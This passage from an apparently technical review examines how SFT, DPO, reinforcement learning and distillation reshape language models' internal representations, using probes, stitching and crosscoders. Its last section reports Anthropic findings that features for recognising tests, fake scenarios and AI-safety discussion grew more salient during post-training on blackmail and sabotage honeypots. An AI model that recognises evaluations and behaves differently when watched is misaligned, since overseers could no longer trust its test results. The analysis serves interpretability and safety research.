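To find the weights responsible, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, a method called model stitching. On the textbook summaries, the upper layers didn't determine the result, which suggests that SFT had changed more than the final step from representation to answer.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′, Apertus | d′, OLMo 2 |
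|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, first 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, first 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Both models have 32 layers, so a fairly small number of early SFT layers was enough to reproduce the decline when the other layers came from the base model. But these hybrids can behave unlike either original checkpoint. With only the first layer from the SFT model, Apertus scored 0.73, better than both. On the chat messages, replacing early SFT layers with base layers could remove the effect of SFT, but putting the first eight SFT layers into the base model wasn't enough to produce it.

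Laubrock then replaced activations at selected positions in one checkpoint with those from the other. At layer 16, exchanging the activations on the text itself had almost no effect. Exchanging those on the question and the words that introduce the answer transferred the whole difference in both directions. In Apertus, this raised the SFT model from −0.04 to 0.41 and lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42.

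The two results are compatible because every layer processes every position. SFT can change how early layers handle the instruction and the question, and so affect what these positions take from the text. The representation of the text sometimes changed too. In the lower layers of Apertus, exchanging the activations on the text transferred between about a quarter and two thirds of the difference, depending on the layer and direction. In OLMo 2, it transferred none.

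This fits the earlier finding that probes transferred well at the text positions but poorly at the last position. That test first rescaled each checkpoint's activations using their own mean and spread, which removes threshold errors like the one in the worked example. Reusing an old probe without rescaling could therefore cause a larger loss of accuracy. Refitted probes at the last position also became less accurate in four of the six model families on at least one set of texts, so in those models post-training both reorganised the information and made some of it harder to read.

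### Negated statements

SFT corrected the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", although probes on the base models could already classify these statements as true or false with perfect accuracy. Stitching showed that the correction came mainly from weights in layers 9 to 16, this time in the middle of the network.

The earlier transplant of statement activations in OLMo 2 might have worked only because the question came before the statement and could already influence those activations. Laubrock therefore repeated the transplant with the statement first, and the SFT model's activations still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12. So SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements in general. In Apertus and two Gemma 3 models, the statement activations transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair. By the middle of the network,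 the repair had reached the positions after the statement in all four models.

Perfect probe accuracy can be misleading. In another test, Laubrock trained probes on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied them to negated ones. In the base models, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. They seem to have tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes trained on plain statements in the SFT models tended to score true negated statements higher, with a d′ of 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 3.05 for Apertus. A truth probe carried over from a base model is therefore worth testing on negations too.

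The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models already answered perfectly, which Laubrock attributes to instruction-like text in their pretraining data. In Olmo 3, SFT lowered d′ from 4.54 to 3.77.

### What 2,000 examples can do

The training data may explain why SFT improves one judgment and worsens another. Laubrock searched the SFT data for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. The data for Apertus showed the same pattern.

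Laubrock tested whether such examples set the direction of the change by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 judgments of German news articles. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers.

| Added examples | News like the training articles | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
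| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Same texts, question about their topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, including texts from AI models that hadn't written any of the training articles. But it made their answers on chat messages worse, seemingly because AI news differs from human news in ways that don't carry over to chats. A base-model probe for AI-written news also tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. Its scores on individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models fine-tuned on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of models fine-tuned on random labels.

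Probes at the text positions transferred almost perfectly between the base model and the fine-tuned models. At the last position, transfer on the newspaper articles lowered d′ by 2.09 after fine-tuning on correct labels and by 0.86 after fine-tuning on random labels, although the random labels hardly changed the model's answers on these articles. The amount of change at the last position is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's judgments change.

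The experiment shows that a small amount of data can change how a model uses information it already has. It doesn't explain the decline in the official OLMo 2. Training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce that decline, perhaps because they were only about 2% of the original data, or because the training used LoRA instead of updating all the weights.

### How DPO limits change

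DPO usually follows SFT, so its reference model is the SFT checkpoint. Li and colleagues give the loss, which for one prompt x with a better response y_w and a worse response y_l is:

L = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model and σ is the logistic function. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference.

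For a single pair, the DPO loss only pushes the model away from its reference, although people often describe it as a pull towards the reference. This push weakens as Δ grows. The loss can pull the model back when preferences conflict. If judges prefer one response over another 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.8, so βΔ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Beyond this point, the 20% of opposing judgments affect the gradient more than the other 80%. If the judges always agree, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, and only the weakening push and the end of training limit the change.

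Even a large Δ may need little change per token. With β = 0.1, the optimum in this example is Δ ≈ 13.9, so the odds between the two whole responses shift by a factor of about a million. But if the preferred response has 500 tokens and the shift comes entirely from making that response more likely, each token's probability has to rise by only about 3% on average. Some recipes average the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, so the same β can have a very different effect.

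The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making both responses less likely, as long as the worse response's log-ratio falls further. The reference is the SFT model, so DPO starts from whatever SFT changed, and nothing in its loss pulls the model back towards the base.

### Comparing preference methods

Similar effects on a model's outputs can come with different changes inside it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early example, a 2024 study of toxicity by Lee and colleagues, DPO made toxic features harder to read with a linear probe in early layers and shifted them to later ones.

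Sinha and colleagues compared six methods on Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. They started from versions that already followed instructions, so they measured the effect of further preference training, not the whole change from a base model. For each method, they trained a small LoRA update on preference data, then fitted probes to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

| Method | How it trains | Effect on how well probes separate the responses |
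|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning on generated responses | Little change |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning, with rewards compared within a group of responses | Better |
| KTO | Single responses labelled desirable or undesirable | Better |
| SimPO | Pairs, without a reference model | Little change |
| DPO | Pairs, with a reference model | Worse in Llama and Qwen |
| ORPO | Pairs, combined with an SFT loss | Worse in Llama and Qwen |

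In crosscoder comparisons, most features remained shared between the two versions under every method. Sinha and colleagues link the decline under DPO to a rotation of the shared features, and the decline under ORPO to weaker shared features. A particular distinction could therefore become harder to read even when most features were shared.

Their explanation of the difference between methods is less convincing. They suggest that training directly on the difference between two responses damages the representation of preferences, but SimPO also trains on response pairs and caused little change. SimPO also lacks the reference model that is supposed to keep a DPO-trained model close to its starting point. Other settings may have differed between the runs, but at least the reference model didn't guarantee that DPO preserved these representations.

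The ORPO results also mix the effect of the method with the effect of a failed training run. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12 under ORPO, and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. The other five methods hardly changed the scores, so it is unclear how much those runs resemble preference training that visibly changes an assistant. The dictionary evidence has a more basic problem, which is that the paper reports dictionaries with 4,096 features but refers to individual features by numbers as high as 15,132, so at least part of the description must be wrong.

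### Expansion and contraction in Tülu

Stages can also have opposite effects. In Tülu 3.1, the activations spread over more directions during SFT and DPO and over fewer during RLVR. Li and colleagues associate the expansion with better performance on data like the training data but less robustness on other data, and the contraction with higher rewards but less varied responses.

Effective rank, their measure of this spread, can return to its earlier value even if the representation doesn't. If SFT adds variance along ten new directions and RLVR removes it along ten existing ones, the rank could end up where it began, with the model using different directions. A rise and then a fall in effective rank therefore doesn't show that RLVR undid the changes made by SFT and DPO.

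High-variance directions can also matter little for a task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the final representation in the OLMo 2 7B base model, accuracy on science questions fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 0.155. Measures of overall geometry may therefore miss the information that determines the answers, and a small change in low-variance directions could matter more than a large change in rank.

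### Would repeated preference rounds add up?

The published OLMo, Tülu and Apertus pipelines each have one DPO stage, while Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO. How far repeated rounds can move a model depends partly on the reference model. If every round keeps the original reference, later rounds mostly refine the same Δ, and pairs the model already ranks correctly have little effect. If each round uses the latest model as its new reference, Δ starts again from zero. In the earlier example, six such rounds could shift the log-odds for similar responses by up to 6 × 13.9 ≈ 83.

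Fresh data may limit this. When the latest model writes both responses, the responses may become harder to tell apart as the model improves. If judges prefer one response only 55% of the time, the optimal Δ at β = 0.1 is about 2 instead of 13.9. But fresh data could also introduce new topics or standards, so each round might change something different.

In Olmo 3, DPO and reinforcement learning together turned the evaluation-awareness direction by less than 4 degrees. As a rough estimate, six rounds of 3.6 degrees each would turn it by about 22 degrees if all the turns went the same way, and by about 9 degrees if they were unrelated. Both totals are well below the 34 to 44 degrees between the base and SFT checkpoints. The estimate assumes that each round turns the direction as little as Olmo 3's later stages did, and it may not hold for concepts that preference data target directly, such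 as refusal.

None of the studies discussed here measured activations after each of several rounds of preference training on fresh data. Sinha and colleagues ran each method once, and the retests on Llama 3.1 compared only the base model and the finished assistant. The refusal results give some reason to expect preference training to have an effect, since the base model's refusal direction failed on Meta's instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B but still worked on a version trained with SFT alone. But the two versions may also have differed in their SFT data, so preference training is only one possible cause.

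## Distillation and reinforcement learning for reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 depend on two methods that early chat models used very little: distillation from a stronger reasoning model, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Distillation can train the student on long stretches of text it would almost never have written, which could change its representations more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own attempts, which should keep changes small, but it can run for thousands of steps.

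### Learning from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on text that the teacher wrote. The student can also learn from the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher writes "Wait" with probability 0.30 and the student with probability 0.01. The teacher's text contains "Wait" in 30% of such places, while the probabilities give the student a target of 0.30 every time. With either method, the average gradient on the student's score for "Wait" is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29. Training on text is only noisier, so with enough text, both methods push the student the same way.

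Whether the teacher or the student generates the training text probably matters more. Off-policy distillation uses the teacher's text and trains the student to make every token more likely, including tokens it would almost never generate. In on-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4, the student generates the text, so training corrects it only in contexts that arise in its own outputs.

Mukherjee and colleagues found some evidence that the number of weights that change depends more on the source of the training text than on the training method. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own correct solutions, 91% of its weights stayed the same, even though this was a form of SFT. DPO usually changes few weights, but it changed about 93% when the model hadn't first been fine-tuned on similar text. These runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The results suggest that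 off-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for its small R1 models, should change a model more than on-policy distillation.

### Backtracking before and after distillation

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and try something else. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that adding a single direction to the activations of DeepSeek's distilled models can make them backtrack more often.

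Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether a backtracking direction exists before distillation. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's responses. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both the base and distilled models on these responses and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They subtracted the average activation to get one backtracking direction for each model.

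The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as reliably as the distilled model's own did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack at all. So the direction survived distillation, but its effect on the output changed. By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the instruct version of the same base model.

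The base direction doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so the effect was not just a push towards one word. But Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that changed course with "no, that's wrong" would have scored zero. The direction was also a poor probe, because it was active in much of the text and its strength didn't reliably show where the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking together. A direction that works for steering may therefore be useless for monitoring. They tested only one distilled model.

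*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes the same idea further by steering a base model through reasoning steps while a reasoning model decides when to take each one. If this works, the base model can already carry out the steps, and training mainly teaches it when to use them. Learning this may still be a substantial gain, since knowing which step to try next is a large part of solving a hard problem, and in this setup that knowledge comes from the trained model.

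### Looking for features that distillation adds

Steering tests only directions that someone thought to look for. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) used crosscoders to search more broadly, including for self-reflection features that are active on words such as "Wait". *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) applied a crosscoder to layer 15 of the distilled Llama that Ward and colleagues studied, then steered the features to see how they affect reasoning.

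Both crosscoders use the original design, whose length penalty can make shared features look new, as Minder and colleagues found. Features that seem to come from distillation may therefore already exist in the base model. This doesn't affect the steering results, because a feature can influence reasoning whether or not it is new.

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used the BatchTopK design, which avoids this penalty. The student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained on its own solutions to maths problems while one of three teachers scored them. For each teacher, they trained one crosscoder on three models: the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher.

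| Teacher | Difference from the student | Features that belong mainly to the teacher | Student's common features whose frequency changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | More reinforcement learning | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Larger, more reinforcement learning | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Larger | 30 | 99.4% |

With all three teachers, no feature belonged mainly to the student after distillation. That test could miss a feature the student had learned from the teacher, because both models would then have it. Yu and colleagues therefore also looked at the features that belonged mainly to the teacher. The student's share of these features' total length was 0.19 both before and after distillation, so the student hadn't acquired them.

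Measuring how often each version of the student uses a feature is harder, because a crosscoder computes one activation strength for all its models together. Let h_B and h_O be the student's activations before and after distillation, and W_B and W_O the matching parts of the encoder. Their contribution to the features is

W_B·h_B + W_O·h_O = ½(W_B + W_O)(h_B + h_O) + ½(W_B − W_O)(h_B − h_O).

The two activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length, so the last term is small, and training hardly determines the difference W_B − W_O. Feeding in only one version's activation would bring in this nearly random difference. Yu and colleagues instead feed the same activation into both student inputs, a method they call the swap readout. This leaves only the sum (W_B + W_O)·h, which training determines well.

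On a typical token, about one in ten active features changed. With the JustRL teacher, the features that changed most included a heavily disproportionate share of those for words where the reasoning changes direction. The feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, and the one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. The differences between the teacher and the original student were similar, with the first feature active 34% less often in the teacher and the second 52% more often.

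There is good evidence that on-policy distillation reuses old features, but in this comparison it changed the activations only slightly. They differed by 7% to 12%, which for activations of equal length corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The student had also already been through SFT on R1's text. If reasoning requires new features, the student could have acquired them during that earlier training.

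Yu and colleagues also studied training the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. With a different teacher, this warm-up raised the student's average score on three maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 22.0%. The student had scored 9.7% before any of this training, and the teacher scored 36.3%. The warm-up added no features either, but it changed how strongly the student used the shared ones, including those for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation.

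They then applied these changes to the features of a student that had skipped the warm-up, without changing its weights. Its accuracy came close to the warmed-up student's, while applying the same changes to shuffled features had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than the feature counts because it shows that using existing features differently is enough to produce most of the warm-up's benefit.

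### Why few changed weights can have nearly full rank

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, which may be why Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left most weights unchanged. The change to each matrix still had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A change to only a few weights can have high rank. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.98% zeros but has full rank. In a low-rank change, every row is a combination of the same few patterns, and scattered nonzero entries almost never have this structure.

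An update with nearly full rank can still be small. Rank counts every direction in which a matrix has any effect, however weak, so an update can have full rank even if nearly all of its strength lies in a few directions.

Rounding could make an update sparse and high-rank even if it was neither before rounding. Suppose training shifts every weight slightly, in a rank-one pattern. In bfloat16, most of these shifts are too small to register. The rest become jumps to the next available value, at positions that depend on the size of each weight. The resulting update is sparse and irregular, and therefore probably close to full rank. Published checkpoints usually contain only the rounded weights. However, nobody has shown that rounding explains all of the sparsity.

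Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights were needed. They repeated one DPO run and one reinforcement learning run, updating only the weights that had changed originally. The new models did at least as well overall. After reinforcement learning, for example, accuracy on a maths benchmark was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% in the original run. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its final value in the original run, which they take as evidence that both runs found nearly the same model.

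This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the reinforcement learning run lasted fewer than 400 steps. With one update per step and a typical learning rate of 0.000001, updates in unrelated directions would move a weight by only about 0.00002 in total. Two runs from the same starting point could therefore agree to within 0.0001 because neither had changed the weights much.

Different runs also tend to change the same weights. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that part of the pretrained network is especially suited to this training. Rounding may also contribute to this overlap, since whether it erases a small change depends partly on the size of the weight, and every run starts from the same weights.

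Longer training seems to affect the share of unchanged weights less than one might expect. In one run, the share fell at first, then levelled off near 80%, and in DeepSeek-R1-Zero it was still 86% after more than 8,000 steps. But R1-Zero is far larger than the model in that run, and larger models tend to have more unchanged weights. After DPO, for example, the share was 81% in the 8B version of Tülu 3 and 95% in the 70B version. R1-Zero's size may therefore hide an effect of its long training.

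Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR mostly avoids changing a weight matrix's principal directions, the input directions it amplifies most, while SFT changes them. This fits the view that RLVR preserves more of the pretrained model, but it doesn't guarantee that activations stay close to the pretrained model's. A direction that the matrix amplifies only weakly could still carry the concept that someone wants to probe.

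A sparse weight change also doesn't guarantee a small activation change. If 14% of the weights in a matrix with 4,096 inputs change, each output number depends on about 570 changed weights, so almost every output number shifts. If the changes are random, the output moves √0.14 ≈ 0.37 times as far as it would if every weight had changed by the same typical amount. Sparsity alone therefore reduces the shift by less than a factor of three, whereas how well the change lines up with the inputs can affect it by a factor of up to 64.

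### A direction that turned by 63 degrees

Activations can change a lot after reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that another developer trained on school maths problems using GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of responses. Nabi gave both models 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and looked for the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt at the last prompt token.

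A probe separated them almost perfectly in both models, with an AUC of 1.00. But the cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged only 0.453 (an angle of 63 degrees) across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations was 0.987 at the first layer and 0.489 at the last. By comparison, DPO and reinforcement learning together turned the evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3 by less than 4 degrees.

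Nabi concludes that training preserved the information but changed how the model encodes it. But the perfect score after training comes from a new probe, so it doesn't show how well the old one would work. We can estimate this roughly by assuming, as before, that activations spread equally in all directions. A best accuracy of 99.75% then implies that the class means are 5.6 standard deviations apart. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.453 to the best one, that distance shrinks to 2.5, and accuracy falls to about 90% if the threshold is reset. At a cosine of 0.173, it would be about 69%.

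The two groups are also very easy to tell apart. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached an AUC of 0.991, so many different directions might separate them. Even within one model, the directions found by two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, which fell to about 0.73 near layer 15, roughly where the directions from the two models also differed most. Some of the apparent rotation of the probe directions may therefore arise because the task allows many directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a direction computed from the class means rotated just as far, and the activations themselves shifted.

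The cause of such a large change is unclear. Nabi didn't train the GRPO checkpoint and doesn't know how long the training lasted or what learning rate it used. Alibaba published both a base and a post-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B. If the checkpoint's developer started from a different version than the one Nabi compared it with, the measured drift would include other training besides GRPO. The last prompt token is also where Laubrock found the largest changes. A cosine of 0.45 is therefore a reason not to assume that directions stay fixed, but it isn't a reliable estimate of what reinforcement learning usually does.

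### Reinforcement learning and SFT from the same base

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with distillation under known training settings. The researchers trained two copies of each starting model for one epoch on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, a form of off-policy distillation. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B.

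| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After GRPO | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After GRPO | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

SFT and GRPO both greatly improved maths, but SFT often made the models worse at other tasks. Crosscoders at the middle layer showed that most features were shared with the starting model after either method. However, SFT produced many more features that seemed to belong only to the trained model, and left some that only the starting model had. GRPO produced few of either kind. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the pairwise comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

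The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for GRPO (0.00005 versus 0.000001), so each SFT step could change the model much more. These settings are normal for the two methods, so the comparison helps predict their effects in practice. But it can't show how much of the difference comes from the rewards, the teacher's text, or the larger steps.

The crosscoders also penalised the length of feature directions, so some features that seem specific to SFT may be shared features that SFT strengthened. The crosscoders had the same design for both methods, so the contrast between the methods is more credible than the number of new features in either.

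This could also explain why Yu and colleagues found no new features after their SFT warm-up. They attribute the difference from Shi and colleagues' result to the source of the text, since Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. But the two studies also used different crosscoder designs, and nobody has applied both designs to the same pair of models.

Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most model-specific features at five points during training. The top 50 stayed much the same with SFT but kept changing until near the end with GRPO. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising features for longer. However, noise could produce the same pattern. They trained a separate crosscoder for each point, and they note elsewhere that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features. If GRPO creates hardly any model-specific features,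 the top 50 differ only slightly from the rest, so small variations between crosscoders could reorder them.

### Fifty features that seem to control generalization

To explain why GRPO helped on tasks outside maths, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the GRPO model on these questions in all five non-maths benchmarks. Setting these features to zero made the GRPO models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Amplifying them made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% correctly.

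If this holds up, the base models already had what they needed to answer these questions, and reinforcement learning made them use it. However, the test included only questions that the base model had answered incorrectly, so changing its answers could only raise its score. Random guessing on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, and four of the ten reported gains were below that. The other six, up to 56%, are harder to explain by guessing. Amplifying the same number of random features would show how much of the gain depends on these particular features.

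The objection that led to the swap readout also applies to how Shi and colleagues chose the features. They passed each model's activations through its own part of the encoder. When two models have very similar activations, training barely constrains how those parts differ, and GRPO models are the case where the activations should be most similar. Some of the measured differences in activity may therefore be arbitrary.

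The base model's score of 20.1% on CommonsenseQA is another reason for caution. The benchmark has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% without further training. The 4B model may have failed to handle the question format, in which case the features could control how the model picks an option rather than a general ability to reason.

All of these runs were also small compared with the training of a frontier model. Nabi's models have 0.6 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues' main student has 1.5 billion, and Shi and colleagues' largest trained model has 8 billion. One epoch of 47,000 problems in batches of 128 is about 370 batches, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. The only evidence here on R1-Zero is a count of changed weights. The closest test of activations over a longer run is the 2,400-step run on Olmo 3 7B, in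 which a probe that was not refitted lost accuracy faster than refitted ones.

### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites evidence for both views. Work by Yue and colleagues (2025) indicates that RLVR only draws out reasoning patterns the base model already has. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models can develop new behaviour when they train on unfamiliar tasks.

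The way GRPO works gives some support to the first view. The model writes several responses to each problem, and each response i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If all responses fail, they all have the same reward, and the group teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. So GRPO can start only from things the model sometimes does. But each improvement changes which responses the model will try next, so a long run could reach solutions that the base model would practically never have found.

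Sullivan and Koller tested both possibilities by training three small base models on school maths problems. After answering, the base models went on to make up further questions. Since the reward depended on the last answer, a model could lose credit for a correct first answer. The table therefore adds two shares that Sullivan and Koller counted separately, the share of problems on which the base model's first answer was correct and the share on which its last answer was correct.

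| Model | Base, correct first or last answer | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% |

Qwen's accuracy rose from 20% to 79% when scored on the last answer alone. About two thirds of this gain came from learning to stop after the first answer, which isn't a new mathematical ability. Llama's and Gemma's accuracy rose to about three or four times the combined base score, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that these models discovered new behaviour.

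The rise in Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 8% to 23% doesn't show that RLVR taught it to solve new problems. If Llama had an 8% chance on every problem before RLVR, it would solve about 74% of them at least once in 16 attempts, so the whole increase could come from RLVR making existing solutions more likely. In reality, the chances vary between problems, and some may be zero. Sampling many answers to each problem from the base model would show whether the trained model solves problems that the base model almost never could.

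Separate evidence suggests that RLVR led Llama and Gemma to develop their own new ways of writing, which varied from run to run. Other small models were given part of the reasoning and had to predict the final answer. They did worse with reasoning from the RLVR-trained versions of Llama and Gemma than from the SFT-trained ones, even when the versions being compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning than separate SFT runs were.

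None of this can establish whether the internal representations changed, because a model can gain a new ability using only old features. Suppose a base model represents each digit of two long numbers but never combines them correctly. Training that teaches later layers to combine the digits would let the model add numbers it couldn't add before, even if a dictionary from the base model still reconstructed the activations at the layer that represents the digits.

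Representations can also change without affecting a model's abilities. If post-training rotated the activations at one layer and the next layer undid the rotation, probes trained on the base model would fail at that layer, but every answer would stay the same, so a test of abilities would not detect the change.

For the same reason, findings about features can't settle the dispute over abilities. Yu and colleagues suggest that if on-policy distillation only changes how a student uses features it already shares with the teacher, the student should succeed more often but not solve new kinds of problems. However, the student could solve new kinds of problems by combining old features in new ways. Backtracking in the distilled Llama may be an example, since the direction existed in the base model, but steering along it never made the base model write "Wait".

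## What the laboratories report about their own frontier models

The experiments on distillation and reinforcement learning used small open models. For a closed frontier assistant, only the developer can compare activations before and after post-training. Most of the comparisons described here come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and one study comes from OpenAI. Both companies publish too little about their post-training to match these results to a particular amount of it.

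### Two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares a snapshot, or checkpoint, from early in post-training with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from post-training. Some of the SAE's features have index numbers above one million, so it probably has at least a million features. The researchers ran both the early checkpoint and the final model on several sets of prompts, averaged each feature's activation over all tokens, and ranked the features by how much this average had changed.

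Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt the model to do something harmful, such as blackmailing someone. Several features that rose strongly in these sets respond to text that seems fake, fictional or machine-generated, and one responds to discussions of AI safety. The table gives their ranks among the ten that rose most in each set.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
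|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | Not in top ten |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Not in top ten | 2 | Not in top ten | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | Not in top ten | 7 | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |

Anthropic concludes that near the start of post-training the model may already have been able to recognise tests, and that this recognition then became more salient. For the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the rise can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. But those scenarios closely resembled ones from its training, so the model may simply have learned to recognise that kind of scenario. The other three sets partly avoid this problem, but their averages included the model's responses, which could mention a test.

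The same lists contain features with no obvious link to testing. A feature for sexual roleplay ranks in the top ten for three of the four sets and first for financial crimes. Others respond to colons in structured data, C# code or Japanese characters. Chopra's small fine-tuning experiments also changed features that seemed unrelated to the task. The evaluation-related features are therefore a selection from a wider set of changes that nobody has explained.

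Feature activations hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining, but changed a lot on ordinary chat questions. However, nine of the ten features whose activations rose most on the chat questions concern where a message begins or how a user phrases a request. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that much of the difference between Gemma 2 2B and its assistant version is at the template tokens. On a sycophancy test, features for factual explanation became more active, and the final model was also less sycophantic.

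Averaging over all tokens can hide rare but important changes. If a feature goes from 0 to 5 on one token in a thousand, its average rises by only 0.005. A feature that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 on every token ranks higher because its average rises by 0.02. A feature that affects whether the model refuses could easily be one that changes on only a few tokens.

### How far the dictionary transferred

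Anthropic reports that the SAE "transferred well to other snapshots", with stable reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction error is a better test than recovered loss, as the Mistral swaps showed, but the card gives no figures, so we can't tell how much either measure changed between snapshots.

The SAE also came from a post-training snapshot, and the comparison was between two stages of post-training. The result therefore suggests that an SAE can still work after the later part of post-training in a frontier model, but the comparison doesn't test whether an SAE from the base model would work on the assistant.

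How much change this comparison misses depends on when the researchers took the early snapshot, which they don't specify. In Olmo 3, nearly all of the turn in the evaluation-awareness direction happened during SFT. If Sonnet 4.5 changed in a similar way and the early snapshot came after SFT, the comparison would miss most of the turn.

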